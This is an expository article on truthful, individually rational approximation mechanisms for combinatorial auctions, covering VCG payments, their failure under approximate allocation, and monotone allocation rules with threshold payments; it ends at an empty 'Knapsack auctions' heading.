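# Truthful and individually rational mechanisms for approximate welfare maximisation

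## What an approximate, truthful and individually rational mechanism must guarantee

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to choose the rules of a collective decision when participants hold private information and act in their own interest. A mechanism collects reports of how much the participants value the possible outcomes, picks an outcome and sets what each participant pays. Auctions are the standard example. By the early 1970s, economists had a complete solution for maximising total value, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the best outcome and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. But finding the best outcome often takes an infeasible amount of time or communication. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to look for mechanisms that secure a guaranteed share of the best total value while ensuring that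 lying does not help participants and taking part does not leave them worse off. Nisan (2014), in the survey *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, calls the tension between computational and game-theoretic constraints the field's central challenge.

### The model and the ratio

Most of the theory concerns the combinatorial auction, the sale of m distinct items to n bidders who care about bundles. Each bidder i has a private valuation vᵢ, a function that assigns a non-negative value vᵢ(S) to every set S of items. The empty set has value 0, and extra items never lower the value, since a bidder can throw them away. An allocation hands bidder i a bundle Sᵢ, with no item going to two bidders. The allocation rule turns the bidders' reports into an allocation, and the payment rule turns them into payments p₁, …, pₙ. Bidder i tries to maximise utility, which is value minus payment:

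uᵢ = vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ

Social welfare is the sum of the bidders' true values for the items they receive, Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ). Payments cancel out because the seller receives whatever the bidders pay. OPT is the highest social welfare that any feasible allocation achieves. Suppose Ann values a pair of items at 10 and either item alone at 0. Bob wants only the first item, which he values at 6, and Carla wants only the second, which she values at 5. Giving Ann the pair yields welfare 10 and splitting it between Bob and Carla yields 11, so OPT is 11.

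A mechanism is an α-approximation, for α ≥ 1, if its welfare with truthful bidders is at least OPT/α on every profile of valuations. An exact mechanism has α = 1. Giving Ann the pair has ratio 1.1 on that one profile, but a mechanism's ratio is its ratio on the worst profile. Many papers write the fraction instead, so their "3/4-approximation" means α = 4/3. If the mechanism tosses coins, its expected welfare over the tosses must be at least OPT/α on every profile. When valuations are drawn from probability distributions, a weaker guarantee compares expected welfare, averaged over both valuations and coin tosses, with expected OPT. A mechanism can meet this guarantee while doing badly on unlikely profiles.

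### Grades of truthfulness

In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether they win but not the price, so bidding their true value makes them win exactly when the price is worth paying. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves that every truthful mechanism in which bidders report their valuations directly works this way. The others' reports fix a price for each outcome, and the mechanism gives the bidder whichever outcome maximises their value minus the price. Otherwise, a bidder could sometimes gain by misreporting. If two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, the bidder would always send the one with the lower price, and if the mechanism failed to pick the bidder's favourite outcome at those prices, the bidder would send a report that produced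 it.

The strength of the truthfulness guarantee depends on what one assumes about the other bidders. Under dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC), telling the truth is a best response to anything the others do. Plain truthfulness (ex post incentive compatibility), the usual standard for combinatorial auctions, requires truth-telling to be a best response only when the others follow their prescribed strategies, whatever their valuations. When all bidders report their valuations at once, the two notions coincide, because any report a rival might send is the honest report of some valuation.

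When bidders speak in turn, an auction can be truthful without being dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). Suppose a second-price auction is run aloud and the second bidder follows this rule: bid 0 if the first bidder says exactly 7, and 100 otherwise. A first bidder with value 10 loses by bidding honestly but wins the item for nothing by saying 7, so the spoken auction is truthful but not DSIC. Collapsing such a protocol into a single round always makes it DSIC and increases communication at most exponentially. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some allocation rules, even with only two participants, DSIC requires an exponential increase.

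A randomised mechanism can be truthful in two senses. A universally truthful mechanism is a random draw from a collection of deterministic truthful mechanisms, so a bidder who saw the coin tosses in advance would still report honestly. Truthfulness in expectation requires only that honesty maximise expected utility over the tosses, which is enough for risk-neutral bidders who cannot see them. Universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation. The converse holds for one item and two bidders, as *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) shows, but fails for three bidders with three possible values each. The choice of definition can also change the achievable ratio. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) constructs a variant of the sale of identical items in which no universally truthful mechanism with polynomial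 communication beats a ratio of 2, while a mechanism that is truthful in expectation gets arbitrarily close to 1.

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is the weakest of these conditions. It requires only that truth-telling be best on average, when the others' values follow a known distribution and they report honestly. Suppose two bidders have independent values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher report wins and pays half of itself. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and so expects r(v − r/2), which is greatest at r = v, so the auction is BIC. It is not truthful, because a bidder with value 0.8 who knew that the rival's value was 0.2 would report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of 0.40. From strongest to weakest, the order is DSIC, truthful (universally truthful if the mechanism is randomised), truthful in expectation, BIC.

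### Individual rationality, and what stops it from being empty

A mechanism is individually rational (IR) if a truthful bidder never ends with negative utility. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) distinguishes versions of IR by when a participant may still leave. Under ex post IR, participants can leave after seeing the outcome and the price, so a truthful bidder's utility must be non-negative for all reports of the others and all coin tosses of the mechanism. A weaker version requires only that utility be non-negative on average over the coin tosses. Interim IR also averages over the others' values, and bidders must decide whether to take part before the auction starts. IR without qualification means ex post IR.

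For risk-neutral bidders, an interim IR mechanism can often be made ex post IR without losing revenue. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) shows how. If a report costs the bidder q on average and wins bundles worth W on average, valued according to that report, interim IR means q ≤ W. The mechanism can instead charge a fraction q/W of the reported value of the bundle the bidder actually gets. The average price of every report stays the same, so incentives do too, and no truthful bidder pays more than their bundle is worth. This can fail when bidders have budgets. If two bidders with 5 to spend each win an item half the time, an interim IR mechanism can charge both of them 5 whoever wins. The new rule would charge the winner 10, which is more than the winner has, so under ex post IR the seller collects only 5.

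IR alone does not restrict the allocation, since the seller can satisfy it with any allocation by paying every bidder a large enough sum. Adding truthfulness does not rule out such payments, because a truthful mechanism stays truthful when the seller pays a bidder an extra sum that depends only on the others' reports. Nisan points to an extreme case, in which the mechanism picks the best allocation and pays each bidder the total value that the others get from it. In the example above, Ann would receive 11, Bob 5 and Carla 6. This auction is truthful, exactly optimal and IR, but the seller gives away the goods and 22 in cash. The usual extra condition is therefore no positive transfers, which means that the mechanism never pays a bidder. Together with ex post IR, it implies 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ vᵢ(Sᵢ), so a bidder who gets nothing pays nothing.

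Truthfulness alone is just as easy to achieve. A mechanism that ignores all reports and gives every item to bidder 1 for free is DSIC and IR, but its ratio is unbounded because bidder 1 may have no use for the items. Giving everything to a bidder chosen uniformly at random guarantees expected welfare of at least OPT/n, because each bidder values the full set of items at least as much as their share of the optimal allocation. In the example, the expected welfare is (10 + 6 + 5)/3 = 7, against an OPT of 11. Since this achieves a ratio of n without any reports, a mechanism that collects reports must achieve a better ratio to justify doing so.

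### Valuation classes and queries

What ratio is possible depends on which valuations the bidders may have. The general class allows every monotone valuation, including Ann's, for whom the two items are complements, worth more together than apart. Ann is also single-minded: she wants one particular bundle and has one value for it. Four narrower classes exclude complements, in increasingly strict ways:

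- Subadditive: v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T.
- XOS: v is the maximum of several additive functions, each of which puts a fixed number on every item and adds them up.
- Submodular: the extra value of an item never grows as the bundle it joins gets larger.
- Gross substitutes: raising the price of some items never makes the bidder drop an item whose price stayed the same.

Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, orders subadditive, XOS, submodular and gross-substitutes valuations so that each class contains the next. With two items, the four classes are identical. For example, suppose a bidder values item a at 6, item b at 5 and both together at 8. This valuation is subadditive because 6 + 5 exceeds 8, and XOS because it is the maximum of the additive functions (6, 2) and (3, 5). It is submodular because b adds 5 to an empty bundle but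 only 2 to a bundle containing a. It satisfies gross substitutes because raising the price of a never reduces the bidder's demand for b.

The classes differ only when there are at least three items. A buyer who needs two litres of water and values each litre at 1 has a submodular valuation over one two-litre bottle and two one-litre bottles. If the large bottle costs 1.10 and the small ones 0.50 each, the buyer takes the two small ones. If the price of one small bottle rises to 0.70, the buyer switches to the large bottle and drops the other small one, even though its price has not changed, so the valuation violates the gross substitutes condition. A worker with time for only one of two jobs has a valuation that is XOS but not submodular if tools a and b earn 2 each on one job and tool c earns 3 on the other. Tool b adds nothing to c alone, but it adds 1 to a and c together. A valuation that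 assigns 1 to any one or two of three items and 2 to all three is subadditive but not XOS, because an additive function that totals 2 on the three items gives some pair at least 4/3, which exceeds the pair's value of 1.

A valuation over 30 items is a list of more than a billion numbers, so a mechanism cannot ask for all of it and has to ask narrower questions. In a value query, the mechanism names a bundle and asks the bidder what it is worth. In a demand query, it sets a price for every item and asks which bundle the bidder would want most. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, proved that demand queries can efficiently simulate value queries. To learn what item j adds to a bundle A, one can price the items of A at zero, set prohibitively high prices on all others except j, and search for the price at which the bidder gives up j. Simulating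 a demand query can take exponentially many value queries. For general valuations, a polynomial number of demand queries is enough for a ratio of min(n, O(√m)), where O(√m) means at most a constant times √m. With a polynomial number of value queries, no algorithm achieves a ratio better than the order of m/log m.

### Why one settles for less than OPT

Even when bidders report truthfully, computation and communication can each prevent an auctioneer from reaching OPT. With single-minded bidders the reports are short, but choosing the best compatible set of winners is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. With general valuations, as Blumrosen and Nisan recount, every protocol that finds the optimal allocation needs exponentially many queries, even with unlimited computation.

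The best approximation ratios for bidders who cooperate are therefore the natural benchmark. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) collects these ratios for protocols with polynomial communication. The table compares them with the ratios of the best deterministic truthful mechanisms that Qiu lists under the same limit.

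| Valuations | Cooperating bidders | Best known deterministic truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| General | order √m | order m/log m |
| Subadditive | 2 | order √(m/log m) |
| XOS | e/(e−1) ≈ 1.58 | order √(m/log m) |
| Submodular | best ratio lies between 1.22 and 1.58 | order √(m/log m) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

For gross substitutes valuations, requiring truthfulness does not reduce the achievable welfare, because polynomial communication suffices to find an optimal allocation and VCG payments then make the mechanism truthful. This holds only for plain truthfulness, not for DSIC. Qiu proved that no deterministic DSIC mechanism with polynomial communication, IR and no positive transfers can achieve a constant approximation ratio for this class.

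Randomisation narrows some of the other gaps. It closes the gap for general valuations, where a randomised truthful mechanism matches the √m ratio achievable when bidders cooperate, as *On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* (2017) notes. There is also no gap for two subadditive bidders. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) proved that no protocol with less than exponential communication beats a ratio of 2, and giving all items to a random bidder is truthful and achieves 2.

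With many subadditive, XOS or submodular bidders, it is open how close mechanisms can come to the guarantees in the cooperative column when bidders are free to lie and to leave. For XOS bidders, *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a universally truthful mechanism with an O(log log m) approximation. Although log log m is only about 4 when m is a million, it grows with m, while the factor of 1.58 for cooperating bidders is constant. It has been proved in a few restricted cases that truthful mechanisms must do worse than is possible with cooperating bidders.

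## VCG payments and why they fail with an approximate allocation

If the auctioneer can find the best allocation exactly, VCG payments make the auction truthful and individually rational with no loss of welfare. If the auctioneer instead uses a faster approximation algorithm but keeps the same payment formula, an honest bidder can lose money, even with only two items and three bidders.

### The mechanism and its proofs

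Each bidder j reports a valuation wⱼ, which may differ from the true valuation vⱼ. The mechanism chooses the allocation (S₁, …, Sₙ) with the highest total reported value. Let OPT₋ᵢ be the highest total that the other bidders could reach if bidder i stayed away. Bidder i pays the loss that their presence causes the others:

pᵢ = OPT₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(Sⱼ)

Bidder i's utility is therefore

uᵢ = [vᵢ(Sᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(Sⱼ)] − OPT₋ᵢ

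Bidder i's report has no effect on the last term. The bracket is the total value of the chosen allocation, using bidder i's true value and the others' reported values. If bidder i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises this bracket, so no other report can make it larger. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is DSIC.

The mechanism is also IR. When bidder i is honest, the bracket equals the best total value with bidder i present, which is at least OPT₋ᵢ because the mechanism could give bidder i nothing. It never pays a bidder, because the other bidders' total value cannot exceed OPT₋ᵢ.

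All this assumes that bidders can pay the amounts the formula gives and that the auctioneer can solve n + 1 optimisation problems, one with all the bidders and one without each bidder in turn. According to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025), modern integer-programming solvers generally handle these problems routinely, even though they are NP-complete. Approximation matters when an auction is too large, or the time available too short, to solve them exactly.

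### Greedy allocation with the VCG formula

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give a small example of the failure in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. Bidder A wants item a and values it at 10. Bidder B wants a and b together and values the pair at 19. Bidder C wants b and values it at 8. A greedy algorithm ranks the bids by value per item (10 for A, 9.5 for B, 8 for C) and accepts each in turn unless it clashes with one already accepted. It accepts A, rejects B and accepts C, which gives a welfare of 18, while OPT is 19.

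| Bidder | Exact VCG | Greedy with the VCG formula |
|---|---|---|
| A (10 for a) | loses, pays 0 | wins, pays 11, utility −1 |
| B (19 for a and b) | wins, pays 18, utility 1 | loses, pays 0 |
| C (8 for b) | loses, pays 0 | wins, pays 0, utility 8 |

Without A, greedy gives B both items, so the others' total is 19, whereas with A present it is only C's 8. A therefore pays 19 − 8 = 11 for an item worth 10, so the mechanism is not IR. Had A bid 9, B would have ranked first and won both items, and A would have paid nothing, so the mechanism is not truthful either. The problem is the combination of greedy with this formula, since Lehmann and colleagues also found payments that make greedy truthful for single-minded bidders, which the next section explains.

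Under the VCG formula, an honest bidder's utility is the welfare the algorithm achieves with that bidder minus the welfare it achieves without them. This difference is never negative for an exact optimiser. With any other algorithm, IR fails whenever a bidder's arrival lowers the welfare the algorithm finds, because the bidder then loses money by being honest. In the example, A's arrival lowers the welfare from 19 to 18.

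Both known fixes have side effects. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, suggest an adjustment that amounts to never charging a bidder more than their bid. A would then pay 10 and break even. But if A valued the item at 100, greedy would choose the best allocation, and an honest A would pay 11. By bidding 9.60, A would still win and pay only 9.60, so the cap creates an incentive to lie that did not exist without it.

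In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) change the allocation instead. They run the algorithm once with all n bidders and once with each bidder removed, then keep the best of the n + 1 results. In the example this finds the optimal allocation, and B pays 18. However, their payment rule still compares the outcome with what the original algorithm achieves without each bidder. Without C, greedy accepts only A and reaches a welfare of 10, so C, who wins nothing, receives 19 − 10 = 9 from the seller. No honest bidder loses money, but the mechanism now makes positive transfers.

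### How much a bidder can gain by lying

The utility formula also limits the damage. With any algorithm in place of the optimiser, bidder i's utility is still the total value of the chosen allocation, counted with bidder i's true value and the others' reports, minus a term that bidder i cannot influence. A lie therefore pays only if it leads the algorithm to a better allocation. The best it can do is move the algorithm from what it finds under honest reporting, with welfare ALG, to the optimum:

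gain from lying ≤ OPT − ALG ≤ (1 − 1/α)·OPT

Here OPT and ALG both use the other bidders' reported values. In the example, OPT − ALG is 1 and A gains exactly 1 by bidding 9, so the first bound is tight. The second bound can be nearly tight. Greedy by value per item has a worst-case ratio of m, which is 2 for two items. If A values a at 1.01 and B values the pair at 2, greedy picks A alone, and A must pay 2 under the formula. A loses 0.99 by bidding truthfully and nothing by bidding below 1, so A gains 0.99 by misreporting. The bound is half of OPT, which is 1.

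Kothari and colleagues derived the bound for auctions of identical units, where they have an algorithm with ratio 1 + ε for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.01, nobody can gain more than about 1% of OPT by misreporting. But OPT is the combined welfare of all bidders, so in an auction with a hundred similar winners, 1% of OPT is about as much as one winner's entire value.

A small gain for each bidder also does not imply a small loss of welfare, as Kothari and colleagues acknowledge. One bidder's profitable lie raises welfare when everyone else is honest, as A's does, but several bidders lying at once can reduce it substantially. Nisan and Ronen consider a sale in which the second-highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If everyone bids honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would then do better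 to bid just below Bob, after which Bob would want to bid below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item.

### Why a better approximation algorithm does not help

Greedy's failure follows from a general result. Nisan and Ronen proved that, for general valuations, VCG payments are truthful only if the algorithm is maximal in range, meaning that it always picks the best of all the allocations it ever produces (leaving aside profiles in which two allocations tie). Greedy is not maximal in range, because it gives both items to B on some profiles but not on the profile above, where that would be best.

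In one direction, an algorithm that is maximal in range runs an exact VCG mechanism on a smaller set of outcomes, so the earlier proof applies. For the converse, truthfulness only rules out improvements that a single bidder can bring about alone, so the proof has to extend this to improvements that need several bidders. Suppose that on profile v the algorithm misses a better allocation y, which it does produce on some other profile w. Let zᵢ be bidder i's valuation in v, except that any bundle containing i's share of y has a very large value. Switch the bidders from w to z one at a time. Truthfulness forces the algorithm to keep choosing y, since otherwise the bidder who just switched would gain by switching back, or would have gained by switching earlier. Then switch them one at a time from z to v. The same reasoning keeps y in place, so the algorithm chooses y on v, which contradicts the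 assumption that it misses y there.

It follows that any truthful mechanism of this kind that is not exactly optimal sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it. If some allocation lies outside the algorithm's range, suppose each bidder has a value of 1 for any set containing their bundle in that allocation and 0 for any other set. The bundles do not overlap, so every bidder could get theirs, but the mechanism cannot produce that outcome. Nisan and Ronen call such mechanisms unreasonable. One example gives all items to the bidder with the highest value for the full set. It is truthful with VCG payments and has a ratio of min(n, m), but if A wants only a and C wants only b, one of them gets nothing.

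The result is harsher when the aim is to minimise cost. Suppose a planner must buy links in a network to connect a sender to several receivers, and each link's owner knows its cost privately. If a truthful mechanism with VCG payments ever picks a tree that is not the cheapest, truthfulness prevents it from switching to the cheapest tree when the costs of all links outside that tree are raised, one owner at a time. The cost of the tree it picks can therefore grow without limit while the optimal cost stays the same.

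These theorems cover VCG payments and their weighted versions, but not randomised algorithms or bounded valuations. A designer who wants exact truthfulness can therefore restrict the allowed allocations, as a later section describes, or use different payments.

### Letting bidders correct the algorithm

Nisan and Ronen address this problem with their second chance mechanism, which uses the fact that, under the VCG formula, a bidder gains from lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a better allocation. Each bidder submits a valuation and an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and returns modified reports for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each appeal's output, chooses the allocation with the highest welfare according to the original reports, and applies the VCG formula. If bidders report honestly, the chosen allocation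 is at least as good as the one the algorithm finds from the original reports alone.

In the example, A can report 10 honestly and attach an appeal that replaces the 10 with 9. Greedy finds a welfare of 18 on the original reports and 19 on the modified ones, so B wins and A pays nothing, just as if A had bid 9. But the appeal is safer than bidding 9. If C bid 9.20 instead of 8, an honest A would win and pay 19 − 9.20 = 9.80, for a gain of 0.20. A would lose this gain by bidding 9 but not by appealing, because the mechanism would compare 19.20 with 19 and keep the original allocation.

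Bidders have reason to be honest because they can always put any useful lie they know in the appeal. Nisan and Ronen prove that a bidder then has an honest strategy and knows of no better one. This holds if the bidder can work out their lies in about the time the algorithm takes, and if those lies exploit only the algorithm and not the other bidders' appeals.

This is weaker than truthfulness, because a bidder who could predict the others' appeals might still profit by misreporting to make those appeals work better. The bidders also take over part of the auctioneer's computation, and with no time limit on appeals, each would submit an optimal algorithm. Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism, though they point to experiments from 1989 in which auctions that let bidders improve a provisional allocation did relatively well.

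### When a small incentive to lie is acceptable

*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) surveys reasons a designer might accept some incentive to lie. Finding a profitable lie takes information and computing time, and some people mind lying, so honesty is still the best choice if the most that anyone can gain is too small to outweigh these burdens. Bidders also rarely know the others' reports. A's bid of 9 is profitable when C bids 8 but does worse than a truthful bid when C bids 9.20, so the expected gain is smaller for a bidder who is unsure about C. In some mechanisms the gain also vanishes as the number of bidders grows. The bound on the gain under approximate VCG grows with OPT, so it does not guarantee that the gain is small.

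The designer can gain a lot by relaxing exact truthfulness. For identical units, Kothari and colleagues reach a ratio of 1 + ε in time polynomial in both the number of bidders and 1/ε. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014) show in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* that achieving this with exact truthfulness and VCG payments is NP-hard when each bidder lists values for a few quantities. With only query access to the valuations, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments cannot beat a ratio of 2 in polynomial time. The two papers allow different kinds of bids, so their results are only loosely comparable.

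*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gain from misreporting when the error comes from the valuations and not from the algorithm. A grid operator wants households to shift their heating or cooling, but few households can put a price on the discomfort. The operator asks each household K questions of the form "would you prefer this adjustment or that one?", estimates a cost function with d parameters from the answers, and runs exact VCG on the estimates. With high probability, no household can gain more than ε_K by answering dishonestly, and no honest household loses more than ε_K, where ε_K is of order d/√K up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε_K takes about four times as many questions. The operator could restore IR, with the same high probability, by paying every household a fixed ε_K, which would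 not affect their incentives.

In simulations with 1,000 questions per household, Landolt and colleagues had one household overstate its cost parameters by 0.1 in its answers. Its utility rose by at most 0.03, compared with 0.19 when the operator paid households their estimated costs. The incentive to misreport is small, but 1,000 questions is far more than most households would answer. The guarantee also assumes that honest answers follow a particular random-choice model with a known amount of noise.

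*Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) covers auctions in which several advertisers share one AI-generated image. Its mechanism approximates the best image by sampling and charges VCG-style prices. The mechanism is not truthful. The incentive to lie shrank as the number of samples grew, but the evidence for this is only experimental.

Not knowing the others' bids is a weaker safeguard against misreporting in repeated auctions, where bidders can learn by trial and error. In *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) simulated energy trading between software agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used VCG payments with a deliberately degraded allocation and a fixed fine for detected lies. With an approximation ratio of 1.25 or better, more than 90% of bids stayed close to the true values. With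 a ratio of 1.67 or worse, the agents consistently learned to misreport. The simulation detects lies by comparing each bid with the agent's true value, which an ordinary auctioneer cannot see.

Shao and colleagues set the fine using a tighter bound on the gain, (1 − 1/α)·C, where C is the most that any one agent can add to welfare. This bound does not hold in general. Suppose 100 bidders each want a different item, worth at most 1 to them. An algorithm serves everyone unless bidder 1 reports exactly 1, in which case it leaves out the ten other bidders with the lowest values. It always secures at least 90% of OPT, so the bound on the gain is 0.1. But if everyone's value is 1, bidder 1 pays 10 if honest and nothing if it reports 0.99, so it gains 10 by misreporting.

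## One private number per bidder: monotone allocation and threshold payments

When bidders may have any valuation, VCG payments keep an approximate auction truthful only if its algorithm is maximal in range, which excludes greedy algorithms and most others. Far more algorithms become usable in the single-parameter setting, where the auctioneer already knows what each bidder wants and only one number, the bidder's value for it, is private. Examples are the sale of one item, the sale of advertising time to companies whose adverts have known lengths, and auctions with single-minded bidders whose bundles are public. *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Mu'alem and Nisan, 2002) calls these last bidders "known single minded".

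### Which allocation rules can be truthful

Fix the other bidders' bids and consider one bidder with value v. Let x(b) be the bidder's probability of winning with bid b, which is always 0 or 1 in a deterministic auction. Let p(b) be the payment, so the bidder's utility is v·x(b) − p(b). The allocation rule is monotone if x(b) never falls as b rises. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that some payment rule makes an allocation rule truthful exactly when the allocation rule is monotone, and that the payments are unique once the payment for a bid of 0 is fixed. Archer and Tardos studied the computational side of the single-parameter setting in 2001.

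To see why truthfulness requires monotonicity, take two possible values y < z. A bidder with value y must not gain by bidding z, and a bidder with value z must not gain by bidding y:

y·x(y) − p(y) ≥ y·x(z) − p(z)

z·x(z) − p(z) ≥ z·x(y) − p(y)

Rearranging both inequalities gives

y·[x(z) − x(y)] ≤ p(z) − p(y) ≤ z·[x(z) − x(y)]

Since y is smaller than z, this is possible only if x(z) ≥ x(y), so the rule is monotone. The same line also determines the payment. Raising the bid from y to z buys some extra chance of winning, at a price per unit between y and z. Cutting the range from 0 to b into ever smaller steps and adding up the charges gives

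p(b) = p(0) + ∫₀ᵇ t dx(t) = p(0) + b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt

Conversely, suppose that x is monotone and the auctioneer charges this payment. By bidding b instead of v, the bidder loses

∫ᵇᵛ [x(t) − x(b)] dt, where the integral runs from b to v.

If b is below v, x(t) is at least x(b) for every t between them, so the loss is not negative. If b is above v, x(t) is at most x(b), but the integral runs from b down to v, so the loss is still not negative. This holds whatever the others bid, so the mechanism is DSIC.

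An honest bidder with value v has utility ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt − p(0). If p(0) = 0, this is never negative, so honest bidders do not lose on average over the mechanism's coin tosses. If the mechanism is deterministic, they never lose, so it is individually rational (IR). The payments are also never negative (no positive transfers).

In the deterministic case, x jumps from 0 to 1 as the bid rises past some threshold θ, which depends only on the others' bids. The integral then simplifies so that a winner pays θ and a loser pays nothing. In a second-price auction, θ is the highest rival bid. Mu'alem and Nisan point out that the auctioneer can find θ without a formula, using a binary search that reruns the algorithm with different bids for the winner, so computing the payments takes polynomial time whenever computing the allocation does. If x is a probability, the auctioneer would need the whole curve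 to compute the integral, but can avoid this by randomly resampling the bid.

### Repairing the greedy auction

Ranking bids by value per item and accepting each one that still fits is a monotone rule, because a higher bid moves a bidder up the list, where fewer earlier winners can block it. Threshold payments therefore fix the auction that failed with the VCG formula. A bids 10 for item a, B bids 19 for a and b together, and C bids 8 for b. A wins as long as A's bid is above B's 9.5 per item, so A pays 9.5. C wins with any positive bid, because A has already blocked B, so C pays nothing. The allocation is unchanged, so welfare is still 18 against an OPT of 19. But A now gains 0.5 instead of losing 1, and would gain nothing by bidding 9.

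Lehmann and colleagues compute the payments directly. For each winner, the auctioneer goes down the list to the first bidder who lost only because of that winner. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of that bidder, or nothing if there is none. The seller can collect very little this way. If one bidder offers 20 for a, another offers 15 for b and a third offers 20 for the pair, the first two win and both pay nothing, because either of them alone would have blocked the third. Exact VCG would collect 5.

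These payments remain truthful when the bundles are private too, if two more conditions hold. A winner must receive exactly the bundle they asked for, and a winning bid must still win if the bidder drops items from the bundle and offers the same price. A single-minded bidder then has no reason to misstate the bundle, because leaving out an item they need makes the rest worthless, and asking for extra items never lowers the threshold. Greedy meets both conditions. Lehmann and colleagues cite a report that bidders for timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, since each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

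### The square-root rule

Greedy's ratio depends on the ranking. Ranking by value per item has a ratio of m, and ranking by total value is equally bad, because a bid of 1.01 for everything beats m separate bids of 1. Lehmann and colleagues rank the bids by

v / √|S|

where |S| is the number of items in the bundle, and prove that this brings the ratio down to √m. The proof charges every winner in the optimal allocation to a greedy winner. If bidder j wins in both allocations, charge j to itself. Otherwise, charge j to the first greedy winner i whose bundle overlaps with j's. There always is one, because greedy rejects a bid only when it clashes with an earlier winner. Since i ranked at least as high as j,

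vⱼ ≤ (vᵢ / √|Sᵢ|) · √|Sⱼ|

Suppose that k optimal winners are charged to i. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of their terms √|Sⱼ| is at most √k times the square root of their total number of items. The optimal winners' bundles do not overlap, so they contain at most m items in total. Each of the k bundles also contains at least one item of Sᵢ, so k is at most |Sᵢ|. Therefore

Σ vⱼ ≤ (vᵢ / √|Sᵢ|) · √|Sᵢ| · √m = √m · vᵢ

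Adding this up over all greedy winners shows that OPT is at most √m times greedy's welfare. The bound is tight. With 100 items, a bid of 10.01 for all of them scores 1.001 and beats 100 single-item bids of 1, so greedy's welfare is 10.01 while the optimum is 100. But in the example with A, B and C, the new ranking gives the optimal allocation, because B scores 19/√2 ≈ 13.4 and wins both items. B needs to beat A's score of 10, so B pays 10√2 ≈ 14.14, compared with 18 under exact VCG.

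A polynomial-time algorithm cannot do much better, even if every bidder is honest. Lehmann and colleagues show this using a graph in which each edge is an item and each vertex is a bidder who will pay 1 for all the edges that touch it. A set of compatible winners is a set of vertices with no edges between them. Large sets of this kind are hard to find even approximately, so achieving a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) in polynomial time, for any fixed ε > 0, would imply that the complexity classes NP and ZPP are equal, which most researchers doubt. So for single-minded bidders, truthfulness and IR worsen the achievable ratio by at most a constant factor. The √m guarantee is weak, but Lehmann and colleagues report that the rule did much better on average in experiments with one distribution of bids.

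When the bundles are public, Mu'alem and Nisan improve the ratio to ε√m for any fixed ε > 0. Their techniques include greedy rankings, exhaustive search over small groups of bids, and running two algorithms and keeping the better result. However, the better of two monotone rules may not be monotone. Suppose one rule lets bidder 1 win with a bid of 10 or more. A second rule never lets bidder 1 win. It picks bidder 2 (value 1) if bidder 1 bids less than 12, and bidder 3 (value 100) otherwise. If bidder 1 bids 11, the first rule has the higher welfare (11 against 1) and bidder 1 wins. If bidder 1 bids 13, the second rule has the higher welfare (100 against 13) and bidder 1 loses. Mu'alem and Nisan exclude such cases by requiring that the welfare of a rule's allocation never rises when a losing bidder raises their bid and never falls when a winning bidder does. Greedy and exhaustive search both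 have this property, and so does the better of any two rules that have it.

### Bidders who want several bundles

The greedy mechanism stops being truthful once a bidder wants more than one bundle. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, Red bids 12 for item a. Green values a at 10, b at 10 and the pair at 30. If Green bids truthfully on all three, the pair ranks first at 15 per item. Green wins both items, pays 24, the threshold for ranking ahead of Red, and gains 6. If Green instead bids 23 for the pair, that bid ranks below Red's at 11.5 per item. Red wins a, and Green gets b for nothing and gains 10. Green profits from the lie because lowering the bid for the pair lets Green's own bid for b win.

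Other payments cannot fix this, because any truthful mechanism must set Green's prices using only Red's bid and give Green the bundle Green likes best at those prices. Let D be the price of the pair minus the price of b when Red bids 12 for a. If Green values b at 1 and the pair at 23, greedy gives Green only b, so D must be at least 22. If Green values b at 11 and the pair at 25, greedy gives Green the pair, so D must be at most 14, which is a contradiction. When each bidder has one private number, a designer only has to check that raising a bid never reduces what the bidder wins. When bidders have several, the allocation must also respond correctly to differences between a bidder's values, which greedy ignores.

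### Knapsack auctions

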